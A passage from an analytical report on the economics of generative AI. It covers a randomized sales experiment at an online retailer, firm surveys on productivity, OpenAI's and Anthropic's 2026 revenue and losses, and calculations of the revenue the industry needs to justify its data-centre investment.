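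### Sales gains at an online retailer

Much of the evidence that AI helps businesses comes from timing individual workers at particular tasks. In *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measured sales, which companies care about more. They worked with one of the world's largest cross-border shopping platforms, which tested generative AI in seven parts of its business between September 2023 and June 2024. In each test, the platform randomly chose which customers, or in one case which products, got the AI version. Prices and everything else stayed the same, so any difference in sales must come from AI.

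| Use of AI | What it replaced | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answering questions before purchase | No live help | Sales up 16.3% |
| Interpreting search queries; writing product descriptions | Existing search software; mostly human writing | Sales up about 2–3% |
| Advertising titles | Mostly human writing | No detectable effect on sales |
| Contesting disputed card payments | Mostly human work | Success rate up 15% |
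| Translating live chats | Mostly human work | Customer satisfaction up 5.2% |

The seventh test covered marketing messages sent to customers' phones. Across the four uses that increased sales, Fang and colleagues estimate a gain of $4.60 to $5.20 a year per consumer. The extra sales came from more people buying, while average order size hardly changed. Customers didn't return more products or leave worse ratings, so the chatbot probably didn't lead them to buy things they regretted.

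AI had the largest effect where the platform had offered shoppers nothing before. Where the platform already had a decent search engine or human writers, AI added a few percent or nothing measurable. A forecast would be much too high if it applied the 16.3 percent effect to other parts of retail, or if it assumed that every retailer will still have an unstaffed help desk in 2030.

An extra $5 in sales per buyer comes to $500 million a year for a platform with 100 million buyers. Profit is a fraction of that, and some shoppers would otherwise have spent the money at another store. Fang and colleagues point out that the gains could shrink if the whole industry adopts the same tools. The AI supplier earns even less. If each buyer asks the chatbot ten questions a year at 0.4 cents each, the supplier collects 4 cents per buyer for helping to produce $5 of sales.

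The platform's managers picked the uses they thought most promising, so the results are probably better than average. But the tests used models from 2023 and 2024, and customers now get much better answers. The platform evidently liked the results, since it went from a handful of AI applications in 2023 to more than 60 in 2025, and its calls to proprietary generative AI tools rose twentyfold between 2024 and 2025. The platform employed one member of the research team and hired two others as consultants, but random assignment leaves less room for bias than a survey would.

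Ramp's own comparison of revenue is much weaker evidence. Its customers in the top quarter for AI spending more than doubled their revenue between November 2022 and December 2025, while those that spent nothing on AI grew theirs by 15 percent. Both groups had grown at similar rates before ChatGPT, so the heavy spenders were not always faster growers. But something other than AI could explain the later gap. A software start-up that raised money in 2023, for example, had both the cash to buy AI and other reasons to grow.

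### Slow integration or small gains

Most firms report little effect from AI so far. Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues said AI had not changed employment or productivity at their firm over the last three years. In the Census Bureau's winter survey, 95.7 percent of businesses said AI had not affected their number of employees, and the rest split almost evenly between increases and decreases. McKinsey's respondents were more positive, but the share who credited AI with any of their organisation's operating profit stayed at 37 percent from 2025 to 2026.

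Optimists reply that companies need years to reorganise around a new technology, as factories did with electricity. Survey data on how little executives use AI supports this view. More than two-thirds of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues use AI regularly, but on average for only 1.5 hours a week. If AI cuts the time a task takes by a quarter, those 1.5 hours replace two hours of work and save half an hour, about 1.25 percent of a 40-hour week. A saving that small would barely show in a company's accounts, even if AI worked very well. But it would be enough for the eight in ten McKinsey respondents who said AI had made them personally more productive to be right.

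The sceptics' best evidence is that wider use of AI has not yet raised reported profits. Over one year, the share of McKinsey's respondents whose organisations were spreading AI across the whole enterprise rose from 38 to 44 percent, while the share crediting AI with some profit stayed at 37 percent. One year is a short test, and many of those organisations will have paid for training and new systems before seeing any benefit. If the share crediting AI with some profit is still 37 percent in 2028, it will be much harder to argue that firms just need time.

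The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect more. On average, they predict that AI will raise productivity at their firms by 1.4 percent over the next three years, with output 0.8 percent higher and employment 0.7 percent lower. In a $30 trillion economy, a 1.4 percent gain would be worth $420 billion a year. That gain is twice what Acemoglu forecasts for a decade, but spread over three years it is only about a third of the yearly pace in Goldman Sachs's 2023 calculation.

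Firms have become good at predicting whether they will use AI, but they are worse at predicting its effects. TechInformed reports a Bureau of Economic Analysis comparison in which just over 20 percent of firms expected in late 2025 to be using AI within six months, and just over 21 percent were. The Federal Reserve (2026) found a similar match for the first half of 2025. But in McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32 percent of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce within a year, about twice the share who now report that it did. If executives overestimate productivity gains by the same factor, the gain would be 0.7 percent in three years, or $210 billion a year.

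The slow-integration view fits the evidence better, because people still use AI for little of their working time and the retail experiments showed real gains where the platform used it. But that view doesn't imply that sellers will collect the trillions. If they collected a tenth of the $420 billion, they would receive $42 billion a year from American businesses, or $21 billion if the gain were half as large.

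How quickly ordinary firms raise their spending matters as much as the size of the gain. The median firm in Ramp's data spent 93 cents, or 6 percent, more per employee in October than in September. If its spending per employee kept growing 6 percent a month, it would take until the spring of 2032 to reach the $801 that the top 10 percent spend today.

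## Current revenue against the revenue the industry needs

OpenAI and Anthropic, the largest companies whose main business is selling AI models, have combined revenue of more than $100 billion a year, most of it from businesses. The best-known estimate of the revenue the industry needs is about $650 billion a year. That figure depends on how much companies invest and what return their investors want, so customers could gain a great deal from AI even if the industry never earns that much.

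### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

OpenAI took in $10 billion from July to September 2026, almost 50 percent more than in the previous three months. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes the recovery to new models, AI agents and aggressive price cuts. But annualized revenue was roughly $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and 20 percent below the company's own expectations, according to Forlini's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (2026).

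Anthropic is ahead, with revenue of $17 billion in the same quarter (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The figure comes from the prospectus Anthropic filed before its stock market listing in November. OpenAI is still private, and its figures reach the public through leaks to journalists.

| July to September 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10.0 billion | $17.0 billion |
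| Revenue in the previous quarter | $6.7 billion | $11.6 billion |
| Growth over a year | Nearly threefold | Twelvefold |
| Adjusted operating result | Loss of $10.9 billion | Profit of about $2.5 billion |
| Operating result with all costs | Loss of $13.5 billion | Loss of $0.6 billion |

The operating result is revenue minus the costs of running the business. The adjusted version leaves out some costs, mainly pay in shares. *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, puts that pay at $2.6 billion for OpenAI. Anthropic also leaves out $2 billion for matching its employees' charitable donations. Pay in shares is a real cost to existing shareholders, so the last row is the better guide to whether customers' payments cover the companies' costs. However, that row also includes Anthropic's donations, which have little to do with selling AI.

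OpenAI's adjusted loss per dollar of revenue fell from $1.50 to $1.09 between the two quarters. But its adjusted costs rose by about $4.1 billion while revenue rose by $3.3 billion, so its total adjusted loss still grew. Some of those costs are for developing future models. OpenAI could cut them without losing current sales, but it would risk falling behind its rivals.

Anthropic's net loss for the first half of the year was far larger than any of these, at $80.7 billion. About this loss, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that $72.4 billion was non-cash. Anthropic had issued notes that convert into its shares, and when the notes rose in value along with the company, it recorded the increase as a loss. Its cash flow over those six months was positive, at $3.9 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

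An equivalent figure for Google is hard to give because the company sells Gemini together with online storage and also uses its models in search, advertising and cloud services. Google could earn a good return on AI without selling many chatbot subscriptions.

### Annualized revenue and partner sales

A growing company's annualized revenue is higher than the revenue it has booked. OpenAI's annualized revenue is $50 billion, but four quarters like its last one would bring in $40 billion. If annualized revenue stays at $50 billion through the end of December, the company will have booked about $35 billion for 2026.

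The $50 billion is also partly a projection. OpenAI combines income from active subscriptions with an estimate of a year's customer usage, based on recent usage (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*). Customers can reduce their usage at any time, and more than half of ChatGPT's new American subscribers leave within a year.

Anthropic and OpenAI also count sales through partners differently. If a business pays a cloud company $100 for access to a model and the cloud company keeps $20, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and a $20 expense, while OpenAI records only $80 on some of these sales. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) reports that OpenAI's method would lower Anthropic's revenue by 6 to 10 percent. Anthropic's revenue last quarter would then have been about $15.3 billion to $16 billion, still more than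 50 percent above OpenAI's.

Using Anthropic's method for both companies narrows the gap much more. At the end of September, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) put OpenAI's annualized revenue at nearly $70 billion. Nine days later, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put it at $50 billion, because the first figure had counted partner sales in full. If the same 40 percent difference applied to the whole quarter, OpenAI's customers paid about $14 billion, and Anthropic's lead was about a fifth.

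Full customer payments are the better measure to compare with required revenue, because the cloud companies also have to pay for data centres. By that measure, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models together bring in about $138 billion a year, with $70 billion from OpenAI's and $68 billion from Anthropic's. The Anthropic figure is its last quarter multiplied by four. The total excludes Google and every other seller.

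### The shrinking consumer share

Consumer subscriptions made up about 75 percent of OpenAI's revenue in 2024 and 60 percent at the beginning of 2026, according to estimates cited by Egan and colleagues. Kitson's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in November that businesses now provide most of the revenue. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026) reports that consumers and businesses each provide about half.

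Subscriptions are losing share because business sales are growing faster, though consumer revenue is still rising. OpenAI's revenue in the first quarter was about $5.7 billion, of which 60 percent, or $3.4 billion, came from consumers and $2.3 billion came from businesses. By the third quarter, each group brought in about $5 billion. Consumer revenue had risen by almost half, and business revenue had more than doubled.

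Anthropic gets about 20 percent of its revenue from consumers, according to the estimates that Egan and colleagues cite, and PitchBook (2026) put the business share at 80 percent in June. One-fifth of last quarter's revenue would be $3.4 billion, the equivalent of 57 million subscriptions at $20 a month. That is hard to believe because only 0.5 percent of American consumers, about 1.3 million people, were paying Anthropic by card in April. Either the consumer share has fallen since or "consumers" includes many programmers who buy $100 and $200 plans for work.

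Even if the 20 percent is right, the two companies' consumer revenue is at most about $34 billion a year, a twentieth of $650 billion. If the trend continues, household subscriptions will provide a shrinking share of the revenue the industry needs. They may still help improve the models, because, as Egan and colleagues note, AI companies generally don't train on business customers' data.

### How to calculate required revenue

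Suppose a company spends $100 on a server that lasts five years. It needs $20 a year just to get its money back. If its investors also want a return of 10 percent a year on the money still tied up in the server, it needs $26.38 a year. Electricity and staff come on top:

**required revenue = investment × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n) + running costs**

Here r is the target return and n is the number of years the equipment lasts. If the same server lasted ten years, the company would need only $16.27 a year before running costs.

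The table applies the formula to $5 trillion, roughly what JPMorgan expected companies to invest in AI infrastructure through 2030. These calculations are new and leave out running costs.

| Life of the equipment | Return of 5% | Return of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $1.2 trillion a year | $1.3 trillion a year |
| 10 years | $650 billion a year | $810 billion a year |
| 15 years | $480 billion a year | $660 billion a year |
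| Forever | $250 billion a year | $500 billion a year |

In November 2025, JPMorgan estimated that a 10 percent return on its modelled investment would require about $650 billion of revenue a year "into perpetuity", as quoted by Tom's Hardware. On an investment of $5 trillion, the return alone would take $500 billion a year, leaving about $150 billion to run the data centres and replace worn-out equipment. Buildings and power lines last for decades, but companies usually expect AI chips to last five or six years. If chips account for a large part of the investment, $650 billion looks low.

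JPMorgan has since raised its forecast of investment through 2030 from $5.1 trillion to $5.5 trillion (Fortune, 2026). Raising the required revenue in the same proportion gives about $700 billion a year.

The consulting firm Bain used a different method in 2025 and reached a much higher figure, about $2 trillion a year by 2030. It estimated that meeting demand for computing would take about $500 billion of investment a year, and that cloud companies normally need about four dollars of revenue to sustain each dollar invested.

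The investment figure is already out of date. JPMorgan's analysts expect the largest cloud companies to spend $650 billion in 2026 (by coincidence, the same number as the required revenue) and more than $1.1 trillion in 2027, according to Fortune. Not all of that is for AI, but applying Bain's ratio to $1.1 trillion would give required revenue of $4.4 trillion a year. Required revenue calculated this way rises whenever companies build more, whether or not customers are willing to pay more.

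### Billions of subscribers

JPMorgan equated its $650 billion to $34.72 a month from every iPhone user, which implies about 1.6 billion people paying. The table shows how many subscribers would be needed at ChatGPT's current prices. These are also new calculations, and they assume that the AI company keeps the whole fee.

| Required revenue per year | At $8 a month | At $20 a month | At $200 a month |
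|---|---|---|---|
| $650 billion | 6.8 billion | 2.7 billion | 270 million |
| $700 billion | 7.3 billion | 2.9 billion | 290 million |
| $1 trillion | 10.4 billion | 4.2 billion | 420 million |
| $2 trillion | 20.8 billion | 8.3 billion | 830 million |

ChatGPT has about 100 million paying subscribers, and reaching $650 billion a year with $20-a-month plans would take 27 times as many. If an app store kept 30 percent of every fee, reaching that amount would take almost 3.9 billion subscribers. Even without that cut, reaching Bain's $2 trillion would take a $20 subscription from roughly everyone alive.

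The $200 plan would need 270 million subscribers, more than two and a half times as many as now pay for ChatGPT at any price. Nearly all the American subscribers in Egan and colleagues' records pay $30 a month or less. Professionals whose work depends on AI may well pay $200, but their employers would often pay it for them, making the professionals business customers.

No seller plans to live on subscriptions alone. The next table divides $650 billion among three sources, using optimistic assumptions for the first two.

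| Source | Assumption | Yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer subscriptions | 500 million people at $20 a month | $120 billion |
| Advertising | 2.5 billion free users at $48 a year each | $120 billion |
| Business sales | Whatever remains | $410 billion |

To bring in the revenue in the first row, AI companies would need five times as many subscribers as ChatGPT has. For the second, they would need to earn as much from each free user as Meta earns from each of its users, at least 19 times what ChatGPT's ads bring in now. Even then, businesses would have to pay $410 billion, almost two-thirds of the total.

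Businesses now spend roughly $100 billion a year on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, counting partner sales in full, so their spending would have to quadruple to reach $410 billion. Subscriptions would need a similar increase, and advertising a much larger one. The increase in business spending is plausible under the larger value forecasts, since $410 billion is 9 to 16 percent of McKinsey's $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion. At Acemoglu's rate of gain, it would be almost 60 percent of what AI saves worldwide, and few businesses would pay that much.

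The revenue target looks harder to reach when converted into a number of employees. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, reports that employers pay an average of less than $75 a month for each person who uses Anthropic's enterprise plan for work other than programming. To reach the target at $75 each, businesses would need to buy access for about 456 million employees, more than three times the private-sector workforce of the United States. Programmers use far more, so the real number would be lower, but the industry would have to find many more tasks that use as much computing as programming does.

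For total revenue to reach $1 trillion with the same income from subscriptions and advertising, business sales would have to be $760 billion, nearly eight times what they are now.

### The case for faster growth

Comparing today's sales with a requirement for 2030 can mislead because revenue has grown so quickly. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $14 billion in February 2026 to $30 billion in April, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. The combined sales of OpenAI and Anthropic, starting from $138 billion, would reach $650 billion in four years if they grew 47 percent a year, $1 trillion at 64 percent, and $2 trillion at 95 percent. Both companies have recently grown much faster than any of these rates.

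Companies can also earn money from AI without selling chatbots, by using the same data centres to target advertisements better and run cloud services for other businesses. In *How is AI being monetized?*, written for JPMorgan's asset management business, Aliaga (2026) says that many of the large cloud companies already earn money from AI indirectly through higher demand for their services. Aliaga describes the $650 billion as possibly feasible but "a high bar".

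But some of that cloud demand comes from the AI companies themselves. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. When it pays a cloud company with investors' money, the cloud company's revenue rises even though no user has paid anything. Counting that revenue towards the $650 billion would treat money invested in the industry as money earned from users.

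Goldman Sachs, by contrast, argues that AI's gains will far exceed its cost. In October 2025 its analysts estimated the present value of the extra income that AI would bring to owners of American capital at $8 trillion, with plausible estimates from $5 trillion to $19 trillion, according to Fortune (2025). They also noted that AI investment was below 1 percent of American GDP, compared with 2 to 5 percent in earlier technology booms. That comparison is now out of date, since the $650 billion that the largest cloud companies are spending this year is about 2 percent of a $30 trillion economy, though some of that spending is abroad or unrelated to AI.

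Even if Goldman's $8 trillion estimate is right, the data centres could still lose money. That figure includes the higher profits of supermarkets, insurers and other firms that use AI, and those firms have no obligation to share them with whoever built the servers. The estimate is a good reason to think the investment is worthwhile for the economy as a whole, but it doesn't show that the investors will get their money back.

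### Losses, debt and falling prices

The fast growth may not last, because it comes from usage that customers can cut rather than from long contracts. OpenAI's annualized revenue barely moved in October and November, and Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from 144 percent to 47 percent. Two months are too few to establish a trend, though, and an unpopular model explains part of OpenAI's pause.

Price cuts make the same revenue growth harder to achieve. Nolan reports that lower prices and contract discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters. Without them, revenue would have grown by about 51 percent instead of 47 percent. Price cuts can also win customers, and OpenAI's strongest quarter came after it cut prices. It isn't clear how much of that growth was revenue taken from rivals, including Anthropic, which would add nothing to the industry's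 total.

OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion of cash this year, Forlini reports, more than its likely revenue. It has $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough for almost three more years at that pace. Anthropic's costs are much closer to its sales, so a company selling AI models does not have to lose as much money as OpenAI does. However, Anthropic's operating expenses grew by 65 percent last quarter, faster than its revenue, mainly because it had to buy computing power on expensive short-term contracts. It expects to replace some of that capacity with cheaper long-term capacity.

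Debt makes the timing of revenue more important because lenders expect interest every year, while shareholders can wait ten years for profits. JPMorgan forecasts $5.5 trillion in AI investment through 2030, including $4.1 trillion of borrowing. At an illustrative interest rate of 6 percent, interest on that debt would be about $246 billion a year, well above the $138 billion that OpenAI's and Anthropic's customers now pay.

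The largest cloud companies are best able to carry that cost. JPMorgan expects their existing businesses to generate more than $900 billion of cash in 2027, but it also expects them to invest more than $1.1 trillion that year, so they would have to borrow or use savings for the remaining $200 billion or so. Smaller companies that rent out computing power have no advertising or software business to help cover the cost.

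If revenue does fall short, those who paid for the data centres will lose money, but users will still benefit. Suppose that serving the ten chatbot users in the earlier example costs the seller $60 a month. The seller collects $40 and loses $20, while its users receive $320 of value that doesn't appear in its accounts.

JPMorgan's analysts named the telecom industry as the precedent they feared most. Around 2000, companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than their customers would pay for, and many went bankrupt. Later owners bought the cable cheaply and used it to carry internet traffic. AI chips would lose their value much faster than cable did, so a similar crash would leave less behind. But the buildings, power connections and trained models would remain, and their next owners would need much less revenue to make a profit.
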